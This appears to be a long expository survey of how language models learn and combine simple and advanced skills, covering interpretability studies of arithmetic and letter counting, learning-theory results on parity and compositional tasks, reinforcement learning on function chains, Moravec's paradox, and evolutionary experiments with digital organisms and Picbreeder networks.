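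The model also uses the last-digit path, a simple arithmetic skill, in a task that doesn't look like arithmetic. The component for adding a 6 and a 9 became active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which the model can get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

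The model can also compute a sum as a step in a longer calculation. When it completed (4 + 5) × 3 with 27, the components for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, as they would for a plain sum, but also fed the 9 into the multiplication. Other components detected that another step was coming.

These traces describe a substitute that only approximates the model, so they can leave out parts of the real calculation. The experiments with replaced components are convincing evidence for the last-digit path. It is less certain that the model has no carrying step, because the tracing may have missed one.

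### One adding mechanism for numbers and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an even clearer case of a model reusing a simple skill. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does much the same for days of the week and hours of the day.

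Only 28 neurons in one layer do most of this adding. They fall into groups that each track the sum in a repeating cycle. For example, the group with a cycle of 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even, and the group with a cycle of 10 tracks its last digit. When Feucht and colleagues switched off all 28, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in that layer, it fell only to 86%. Almost all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

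Researchers used activation patching to copy the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, and the model wrote the sum as a number. Even for month questions it had got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, it still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert a number like 30 into a month.

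The model was also unable to do the matching conversion when asked directly, as in finding the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. Yet it correctly answered 82% of the questions about months when the interval was a year or less. In a paired test, this would count as solving a harder problem without being able to do one of its parts. But the model may convert 14 to February without calculating a remainder, perhaps because it has learned which month goes with each number. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how it makes the conversion.

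*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests how to reconcile a shared mechanism for addition with the collection of narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. It describes Llama's mechanism as general and reliable, but made up of parallel computations that are ambiguous alone and give a definite answer together. Both studies of addition found neurons that each supply a partial clue. Whether such a collection counts as a procedure depends partly on how "procedure" is defined and partly on how well the collection works beyond the numbers tested, which were no larger than 100 in Feucht's study.

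### Carrying as an estimate

Long sums do require carrying, and models seem to estimate the carry instead of applying a yes-or-no rule. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, trained probes on Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model usually had the right total for each column, but its internal state represented the carry as a continuous quantity:

carry estimate = total of the next column ÷ 10 + total of the column after that ÷ 100 + …

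In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit of the answer, 651, is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

A small error in the estimate doesn't change the digit at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can push the value past 2 and make the digit one too high. Wrong answers clustered near whole numbers. This pattern fits the borderline carrying errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models, and resembles how small networks learn sums from the highest digit down. When Qwen wrote the wrong digit, a probe could often still recover the correct one, and a check that compared the column total with the carry estimate corrected many errors. The model therefore has a way to carry, but it becomes unreliable when the estimate is close to a whole number.

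### Letter counts that don't reach the answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested a much simpler skill, counting how often a letter occurs in a word, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and the models had to give it immediately. Most models scored only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1.

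Yet probes could recover the correct count from the state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words the probes had never seen. So tokenisation had not hidden the spelling from the models. The probes were less accurate at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information had apparently been lost by then.

Datta and colleagues argue that the models they tested often compute the right count and then suppress it. Using the logit lens, they found that the wrong answer became more likely than the right one in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the final layer shifted about 9% of the probability away from the correct answer, and other parts of the last two layers shifted another 12%. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

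That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The shift was measured only on questions that the models got wrong, where the wrong answer has to be ahead by the last layer. If earlier layers give little probability to any number, the gap between the wrong and right answers will open late whether or not anything suppresses the right one. Patching gave better support by identifying one attention component in Qwen's final layer that worked against the correct count. The decisive test would be to switch off the suspected components and see whether the model starts to count correctly.

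Datta and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each letter on thousands of labelled examples, so a probe may have learned to turn information about spelling into a count when the model never did. Feucht's result with months is better evidence that a model can compute a correct answer without outputting it, because the model itself wrote the sum when given a suitable prompt. For letters, it is safer to conclude that the models contain enough information about spelling to count, but either don't complete the count or don't use it. Bai and Mehrotra found that counts remain readable in models that answer wrongly, which leaves the same two possibilities open.

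### Skills that nobody taught

Models can also learn skills that their task doesn't seem to require. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem described how several quantities depended on one another and asked for one of them. The training solutions showed only the steps needed for the answer.

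For example, the problem might be to find Y, given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, and leaves out E. The models learned to write such solutions with 99% accuracy on problems like those in training, and often succeeded on longer ones. To leave out E from the start, a model has to determine before it writes anything that E won't be needed.

By the end of the question, probes could identify from a model's internal state which quantities were necessary to solve it. The same probes did much worse on a transformer with random weights, so their accuracy didn't come from the probes alone. Errors in the model's plan also matched errors in its solutions. When a model included an unnecessary step, the probe had usually identified that quantity as necessary before the solution began.

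The models also worked out which quantities depended on which, including quantities that weren't needed to answer the question. Ye and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually start from the question and work backwards through what they need. The models' training data didn't require them to work out the unneeded dependencies, and no example demonstrated it.

Recording every dependency may still be useful to a transformer. When the question comes last, the model processes the rest of the problem before it reaches the question and can't go back to change its states for earlier positions, so having all the dependencies recorded prepares it for any question. But the models also did this when the question came first, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps it is easier to learn to process every quantity the same way than to pick out the useful ones.

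### Which prerequisites survive

These findings make the first sense of "prerequisite", a skill that teachers have to teach first, less useful for describing language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the single-digit sums that children memorise but apparently not the carrying they learn next at school, and Ye's models learned to plan without being taught to. A school curriculum is therefore a poor guide to which skills a model must have.

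In the second sense, a part belongs to a task by definition, whatever happens inside the network. For example, a question about the year a film's director was born involves the director, even if identifying the director isn't a detectable step in the model's answer. This makes it less puzzling when a model gives the right year but later fails to name the director. It may have learned to associate the year directly with the film, without learning the general skill of combining the two facts.

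These methods can directly test only the third sense of "prerequisite", an operation that the model uses. Addition is a prerequisite in this sense for Llama 3.1 8B's answers about months, because the model uses the same neurons for both and the sum determines the month. The ability to calculate remainders on request is not a prerequisite for those answers. This result applies to one model and one kind of question, and another model might count through the months one by one.

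Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A reasoning model that writes "August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14" can use the sum in its next step even if it never learned to combine the facts internally.

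## What learning theory says about learning a whole without its parts

A network can learn a skill only if some setting of its weights produces the skill and training finds that setting. Training can fail even when such a setting exists. The two-layer network of Bai and colleagues, for example, was capable of multiplying four-digit numbers, but ordinary training never found the weights for it. Learning theorists study this gap by proving how many examples or training steps a task requires. Their proofs rely on artificial tasks and simplified networks, so they are more useful for showing what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does in a real language model.

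### Ten hidden positions

Suppose a learner sees strings of 50 random bits, each labeled "odd" or "even". The label is "odd" if 10 particular positions, the same in every string, contain an odd number of ones. The learner isn't told which positions these are. This is a parity problem, and it is harder than the question GPT-5.2 got wrong about the string 11000, where every position counts and the question includes the rule.

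A small network can easily compute the answer once its weights pick out the right positions. The difficulty is finding them:

number of possible sets = 50! ÷ (10! × 40!) ≈ 10.3 billion

No single bit helps predict the answer, because strings are odd half the time whether a given hidden position holds a one or a zero. Even a learner that tracked nine of the ten positions would do no better than guessing, just as you can't predict the units digit of a sum when one of the numbers is missing. Training therefore has nothing to build on until the network has all ten positions.

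The problem is hard for networks because of how they learn, not because the examples contain too little information. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 40 examples are usually enough to leave only the right one. A conventional program can find it quickly by treating the labels as a system of equations.

Partial results make the task much easier. Suppose each example also gives the answer for the first hidden position alone, then for the first two together, and so on up to all ten. The learner can find the first position among 50 candidates, the second among the remaining 49, and the last among 41. It considers 50 + 49 + … + 41 = 455 candidates in total, instead of 10.3 billion.

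Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a version of this idea in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. In their task, half of the positions in the string matter, and the training examples give the parity of pairs of these hidden positions, then of pairs of pairs, up to the final answer. The number of training steps that a simple recurrent network (an older design that reads one token at a time) needs grows polynomially with the length of the string when the examples include these intermediate parities, and exponentially when they don't.

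During training, the network sees the correct partial results, but afterwards it must write its own, so an early mistake could spoil the rest. Wies and colleagues proved that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the steps. With 32 bits, 16 of which matter, there are 15 steps. If each step has an error rate of 0.1%, the final answer will be wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

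They also tested a transformer the size of BERT, an early language model. It learned the 32-bit problem easily with partial results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps. When a network began to beat chance, it soon became almost perfect, as one would expect if finding most of the positions doesn't help until all of them are found.

The proof extends beyond parity to show that, with enough partial results, a network can efficiently learn any task that a computer can perform in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks can't be learned efficiently from questions and final answers alone, so a learner needs help with the parts.

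The parity result applies only to gradient descent that uses all the data at every step, and Wies and colleagues note that networks with specially designed starting weights can learn parities efficiently. They do not settle which ordinary tasks require partial results or whether a few would be enough.

### Staircases

A network can also benefit from simpler parts that nobody labels separately. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, wrote each bit as +1 or −1, so that multiplying several bits gives their parity. They then compared a single product of ten bits with a sum that builds up to it:

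S = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈x₉x₁₀

The learner sees only the total, S, but it can detect the effect of x₁ because S averages 1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1. The effect of x₂ is harder to detect because the second bit raises the total when x₁ is +1 and lowers it when x₁ is −1, and these effects cancel out on average. A network that already tracks x₁ can separate the two cases and detect x₂. It can then find x₃ in the same way, and so on up the staircase.

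In the experiment, the strings had 30 bits, so there were about 30 million possible sets of ten bits. A five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms from shortest to longest. With the same training settings, the same network made no progress on the ten-bit product alone, although that product is the last term of the staircase.

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) worked out which functions a two-layer network can learn when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the length of the input string. The terms of such a function must fit into an order where each one introduces at most one new bit.

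| Function | Meets the condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | Yes | Each term adds one new bit |
| z₁z₂z₃ | No | The only term has three new bits |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | No | The last term adds two new bits |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | Yes | The last term adds no new bits |

The condition is necessary, and it is sufficient for almost any choice of weights on the terms, though some symmetric functions are exceptions. A function that fails the condition can still be learned, but it takes more examples. With 50 bits, for instance, there are only 19,600 possible sets of three, so learning a product of three bits is still feasible.

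A person would probably work out the parity of four bits by finding the parity of two, then three, then four. The function in the last row of the table has no term for two or three bits, but the network can still learn the parity of all four because it can use the single-bit terms to find which positions matter. The parts that make a skill learnable therefore don't have to be the steps of a written solution.

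### Training with and without easy cases

A one-layer transformer can represent a parity, but Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task that is thought to need more layers as it gets longer. They give a one-round example in ordinary language. If John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, on what day does John play? The text gives John's position and the day of the game, but the model must already know that a quarterback plays football.

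Their artificial task chains k rounds of this kind. In each round, the model looks up an item in a table that it has to learn during training, then looks up the result in a table given in the input. Each table has N items. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the chain. The first layer completes one round, and each later layer joins two stretches of the chain, which doubles the number of rounds completed. For example, five layers can handle 16 rounds.

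Whether training finds these weights depends on the examples:

| Training data | Cost of learning k rounds |
|---|---|
| Only k-round problems | At least N raised to a power proportional to k |
| Problems with 1, 2, 4, … up to k rounds | About k⁴ × N⁶ examples of each length are enough |

When the number of rounds doubles, the training required with easy cases goes up 16-fold, while the minimum required without them is squared. This minimum is measured in examples or computing time, and applies to methods that learn from averages over many examples, a common approximation of how networks are trained. As with parity, roughly k × N × log N examples would in principle contain enough information to learn the task.

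Wang and colleagues proved that a model can also learn from a random mixture of easy and hard cases. It still learns short chains before long ones, because a layer gets no useful signal until the layers below it have learned their part. The same thing may happen in pretraining, where models also acquire skills in a fairly regular order.

These proofs use a simplified transformer with some of its weights fixed in advance, but a test with a standard transformer gave a similar result. The standard model learned the four-round task from 100,000 examples of one, two and four rounds, but failed to learn it from four-round examples alone.

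Pretraining text is much more like the mixture, because it includes both times tables and algebraic geometry. These results therefore predict difficulty mainly with skills whose easier cases are missing from the text, not with advanced skills in general.

### Combinations that no text contains

People can combine skills in far more ways than any collection of text could show. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion groups of four. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that models nevertheless become competent at most such combinations as they grow. Their argument depends on several assumptions:

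- Each piece of text requires a fixed number of skills, which are drawn independently and at random from a large set.
- There are far more pieces of text than skills.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text, and its errors on them closely track its excess loss, the part of its prediction error that a perfect model would avoid.
- Excess loss falls by about half when the model and its training data both become ten times larger, in line with measured scaling laws.

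A model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that require that skill. Its competence on a pair of skills is the share it answers correctly on texts that require both.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a tenfold increase in scale reduces this to 5%. If we join the texts into random pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the pairs. Each pair of texts requires twice as many skills as a single text, and we can group those skills into random pairs too. The larger model therefore has the same minimum level of competence on pairs of skills as the smaller model had on single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale extends this minimum to groups of four skills.

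This is consistent with the results on parity. Arora and Goyal assume that the loss will fall and don't explain how training lowers it. Also, if a combination of skills is as hard to learn as a parity but rare in text, a model can fail at it completely with almost no effect on its average loss.

The theory also allows for missing skills. A typical guarantee would be that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of no more than 16%, with no limit on the error rates of the other 20%. However, the theory can't explain how a model could be good at most combinations that involve a skill but bad at the skill itself. A text that requires two skills counts towards the score for each of them, so a skill's score is the average over its combinations. Arora and Goyal counted this way to avoid having to define what combining skills means, but it rules out by definition the kind of gap that paired tests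 are meant to detect.

### From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))

In practice, models that have learned the parts often need some training in combining them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 functions that change a string of characters to Llama 3.1 8B. One function shortens each run of a repeated character to a single character, and another puts the marks « and » around every character. Applied in that order, they turn "aab" into "«a»«b»". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't infer from the names what they did.

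After the model had learned the functions, the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning that scored only its final answers. When they used only single functions in this training, the model reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on chains of two. If it had applied one function after the other with independent errors, it would have scored about 81% (0.9²). On longer chains, it scored close to zero.

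After reinforcement learning on chains of two, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. The test chains used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning, so the model couldn't have memorised the combinations. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained it to imitate correct solutions to chains of two, its accuracy on chains of three improved by less than 1%.

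The model still depended on the parts. After training on chains, 55% of its failures came from getting a single function wrong. Its new ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It solved 35% of the problems at the third level of difficulty without training on combined Countdown problems, but it had already learned the basic Countdown skills.

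Other studies found that practice on separate skills isn't enough to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed on problems that required two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-weight model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-weight model. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

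Researchers disagree about whether this counts as learning a new skill. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. They then used reinforcement learning to train them on longer puzzles. Models taught both methods learned which to use and got at least 95% right. Models taught only one hardly improved on puzzles suited to the other, and no model developed a new method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard solving longer chains as an improvement of an existing method. Yuan's results fit that description, since the model could already solve a few chains of three before training on chains.

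### Which combinations the training data must cover

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested more directly whether scale is enough. They used multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, and built each task by combining a few modules, such as three out of 16. They trained the networks on some combinations and tested them on others. Larger networks and more training combinations both improved results on the unseen combinations, and the number needed for training grew more slowly than the number possible.

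They also proved that a network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. Memorising every combination separately would take exponentially more neurons. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the compact solution.

Scale helped only if the training data included all the modules and connected them. A network that never saw a module generally failed on tasks that used it. Suppose instead that the network sees every module, but modules 1 to 3 appear only with one another, and so do modules 4 to 6. Different rules for combining the two groups would then fit the training data equally well, so no learner could tell which was right. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* similarly found that transformers could not use a fact as the second step of a chain if they had only seen it alone. Results also got noticeably worse when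 a few modules were very rare, though not when a few were very common.

When a network succeeded on new combinations, the modules used in the task could usually be identified by probing the network's internal state. When a network failed, this information was often missing from the deeper layers, even if the input had stated it explicitly. The networks that generalised best were therefore those that represented the parts internally. All of these training experiments used artificial tasks, and Redhardt and colleagues point out that nobody knows what coverage real-world data would need.

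### When the design makes copying hard

Some simple skills are hard to learn because of the network's design. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied a task in which the network must copy a single token. The network trains on examples such as A → A, B → B and C → C, and then has to copy D, which it has never seen.

They proved that a transformer with a single attention layer fails to generalise in this way if it represents each token by a very long list of random numbers. Training on A adjusts the weights for inputs whose lists resemble A's. Long random lists barely resemble each other, so the adjustment has almost no effect on D. Longer lists usually make a model more capable, but they make this problem worse.

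The repair adds one parameter to each attention head, the unit that carries out one attention operation. A head normally passes a token's list of numbers through a learned transformation. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added a second path that passes on the original list, multiplied by an adjustable number b. Training on A, B and C can increase b, which helps the network copy every token, including D. Current models' trouble with long repetitive strings is a different problem, because repetition plays no part in this failure.

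The same study shows that a transformer can learn a seemingly harder skill with unseen symbols. After enough varied examples, it can tell whether two new symbols are the same or different, or which of two variables a short program prints. The answer in these tasks is a fixed label such as +1 or −1, so the network never has to produce the new symbol. A person who could tell that two unfamiliar symbols match could also repeat one of them, but for a transformer these are separate problems, and comparing symbols can be easier to learn than writing them.

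The failure proof covers only the start of training, and the two results use somewhat different simplified networks. Also, nearly every token a pretrained language model will have to copy appeared in its training data. Even so, GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million weights, predicted Wikipedia text slightly better when the researchers trained it with two such parameters added to each head (288 in all). In the standard pretrained GPT-2, some heads had already developed a pattern similar to the one these parameters provide. This may be why the pretrained model learned a new task with abstract symbols better than a copy that started from random weights.

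## The explanation from missing evolutionary pressure

Learning theory explains how training can miss a skill that a network is able to represent. It doesn't explain why such gaps seem rarer in people, since someone who can prove a theorem can almost always copy a line of text as well. One popular explanation is that evolution closed these gaps in people, while nothing in training does the same for language models. The argument has four steps:

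1. An animal that can't judge distances, or forgets a predator that has gone behind a tree, is likely to die without offspring. Over many generations, natural selection removes most serious faults in basic abilities.
2. People learn recent skills such as reading and arithmetic with brains that this process shaped, so their advanced skills rest on tested foundations.
3. Training changes a model only in ways that reduce its prediction error or increase its reward. A missing foundation matters only as far as it affects those scores.
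4. A model can therefore keep the gap while its advanced skills improve.

Suppose that only 1% of the tasks in reinforcement learning call for a certain simple skill, and that the model has a workaround that succeeds on 90% of them. Learning the skill properly would raise the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training has little reason to favour it. Natural selection can act on small disadvantages because they compound. If a trait reduces the number of surviving offspring by 1% in each generation, this is how its frequency changes relative to the alternative over 1,000 generations:

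0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

The third step fits the evidence from Huang and colleagues that small models fail to learn rare tasks. They also found that a model represented the features needed for a task more clearly when the model was larger or the task was more frequent.

But the third step works only for some kinds of prerequisite. If a model uses a simple operation to carry out an advanced skill, a fault in that operation lowers its score on the advanced skill, and training penalises the fault. The fault can persist only if the model can do the advanced task another way, or if the fault appears only in rare cases.

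### Moravec's paradox

The evolutionary part of the argument comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In passages that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. His explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and so seems difficult only because people haven't mastered it.

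This claim is about which abilities are hard to build into a machine. The argument about missing foundations includes the further claim that a machine can have the newer ability without the older one. Moravec's own account makes that less likely, because he describes human reasoning as effective only when older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find these less interesting than tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of the four kinds. Across all 400, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for computers. But if researchers discuss only the 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other,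 it will seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for computers.

Collections of amusing AI mistakes have the same bias. People remember that a model miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but not the thousands of equally simple questions it got right. Paired tests are less prone to this bias because they count all four outcomes, although researchers still choose which pairs to test.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may depend too heavily on older abilities for a machine to learn it as a separate skill. The programs that impressed Moravec, such as the 1970s planning system STRIPS, worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. Computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem, improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began training large neural networks on graphics chips.

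The essay describes expert reasoning in open-ended fields, such as scientific research, as an unsolved problem. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 weaken that claim, at least for mathematics. But they fit another of Narayanan's suggestions, that AI reasons best where its answers can be checked quickly and accurately, as a program can do for a formal proof but not for a legal argument.

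### What evolution could have supplied

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, developed Moravec's explanation further in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil argues that natural selection refines an ability only if it is both old and valuable for survival or reproduction. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when other members of the species are bad at it. This may be why computers exchange information so much faster than people.

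Erdil also argues that heavily selected abilities seem easy because nearly everyone has them to a similar degree, and people tend to judge difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest. Mathematicians differ greatly in ability, so mathematics looks hard. In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research before jobs such as plumbing and surgery. AI's progress in mathematics fits this forecast, but Erdil also based the forecast on the availability of training data, so the progress doesn't test the evolutionary explanation separately.

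But genes can't store most of what a brain knows. Erdil estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which would take 100 terabytes to describe at one byte each. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, under a hundred-thousandth of that. So evolution must have shaped how the brain is built, how it learns and some basic instincts, with most specific skills learned during a lifetime.

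This weakens the second step for many of the skills that models lack. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so natural selection can't have selected people for copying long strings of letters correctly. Children learn to do this, just as they learn to carry digits and read clocks. Evolution may have given them attention and memory that make these skills easier to learn, but that is a claim about how people learn in general. The argument is more plausible for abilities that matter to animals, such as keeping track of hidden objects.

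### Three explanations for missing core knowledge

Psychologists use "core knowledge" to mean the simple principles about objects, actions, number, space and other people that infants seem to grasp very early. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025), who also worked on the CoreCognition benchmark, consider three reasons models might lack it.

The first is that people are born with specialised mental faculties and models are not. People online often say that humans have "hardwired priors", built-in expectations that models have to reconstruct from text. Luo and colleagues consider this inconclusive. Infants may learn what looks innate very quickly from their first experiences. Even if people do need built-in faculties, a different kind of learner might acquire the same knowledge from data.

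The second possibility is that models have the knowledge but can't easily retrieve it. A recipe appears in a few recognisable places in the training text, whereas the principle that an object keeps its size as it moves away is implicit in countless passages but rarely stated. A model might therefore represent the principle in too scattered a form to apply it reliably. This would explain why models did better on CoreCognition when the prompt described the ability being tested.

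The third explanation is that models are trained on simple and advanced ideas at the same time, whereas children build advanced ideas on simple ones. Luo and colleagues regard this as a problem with the training data, which developers could change. They conclude that none of the three explanations rules out core knowledge in current architectures.

As a remedy, Luo and colleagues propose turning experiments designed for children into training data. In Piaget's three-mountain task, a child looks at a model landscape and chooses the picture that shows what a doll sees from another side. A physics simulator could generate huge numbers of variations with different landscapes, viewpoints and questions. They present this as a plan and don't report a trained model. A proper test would also need to check whether the model can take another viewpoint in quite different scenes, because it might learn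 only to solve mountain puzzles.

### Digital organisms

Researchers can test part of the evolutionary argument by running evolution on a computer and choosing which abilities to reward. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for computing time. An organism received extra computing time for performing logic functions on strings of zeros and ones.

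The organisms had only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. They had to build every other function from it. The most complex function, EQU, marks the positions where two strings match. It takes at least five NAND operations and earned the largest reward.

| Functions that earned extra time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
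| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. EQU evolved at least once no matter which one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, so none of them was essential. But the organisms did need rewards for some simpler functions. In one closely studied population, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 instructions to do so, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions.

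These results support the idea that selection builds complex abilities from simpler ones. They give less support to the fourth step of the argument, because organisms that were not rewarded for simple functions never developed EQU, even with gaps beneath it. If language models worked the same way, a model without the simpler skills would also lack the advanced one. But language models learn from corrections to their prediction for every token rather than from random mutations, and the training text usually includes simple cases as well as difficult ones.

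Evolution also produced a complex ability with simple ones missing. The first organism in that population to perform EQU could no longer perform NAND or AND as separate functions. Its parent had lost NAND through a harmful mutation, and when Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The organism still used the NAND instruction as a component of its EQU program. Its later descendants performed all nine functions, each of which earned them extra time.

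In a later experiment, reported in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues removed the larger rewards for harder functions and added parasites, which could infect a host only if both performed the same function. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Hosts could avoid infection by switching to functions that the parasites didn't yet perform, and the functions they switched to tended to become more complex over time.

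Most of the hosts performed only one function. More parasites could have infected a host that also performed a simpler one, so selection worked against having both. Evolution therefore preserves simple abilities when they are useful, alone or as parts of something else, and not just because complex ones evolved from them. The same is true of training.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined whether two networks with the same output can differ in what they have learned. They compared small networks that each draw one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre.

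One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked. The site then made random changes to the networks that drew those images, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Over many rounds, this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error.

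The two skulls look identical. To see how each network produced its skull, the researchers plotted each neuron's response at every pixel. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape and to features such as the mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the two halves didn't match until the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture.

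Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation unified and factored, and the second fractured and entangled. They suggest that the order of learning explains the difference. The evolved network's ancestors produced symmetrical images long before any of them produced a skull, so later networks inherited the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start.

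They suspect that something similar happens in language models. Pretraining text includes both arithmetic and calculus from the beginning. Predicting a calculus solution may require some arithmetic before the model has learned a general method for it, so training might produce separate arithmetic rules for calculus. The model could then do sums correctly in calculus problems but fail at the same sums elsewhere, because its calculus skill would rest on those narrow rules instead of general arithmetic.

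In their example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. However, the shared adding mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that models can unify a skill without being taught its uses in sequence.

### From one picture to a language model

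The skull networks prove that we can't tell how a network produces its outputs just from seeing that they are correct, even on every possible input. They can't show how often language models are fractured. The skull network was trained on every pixel it would ever have to colour, so using one rule for both halves had no advantage. A language model constantly has to predict new text, where a general rule will often work better than a collection of special cases. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many different skulls would lead a network to learn symmetry.

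The skulls also don't show that evolution is crucial. Picbreeder networks survived because visitors liked their pictures, and none were eliminated for lacking a basic ability. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, aimed directly at reproducing finished Picbreeder images, produced far more bloated networks than the originals. They therefore suspect that searching without a fixed target matters more than evolution does.

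Who guides the search may also matter. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models instead of human visitors. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it lacked cleanly separate controls for features such as the eyes and mouth.

Gradient descent can also do better under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its weights. Some of the intermediate patterns became symmetrical. They got a similar effect in ordinary densely connected networks by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others and training the rest. Both wiring and depth mattered, and the best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

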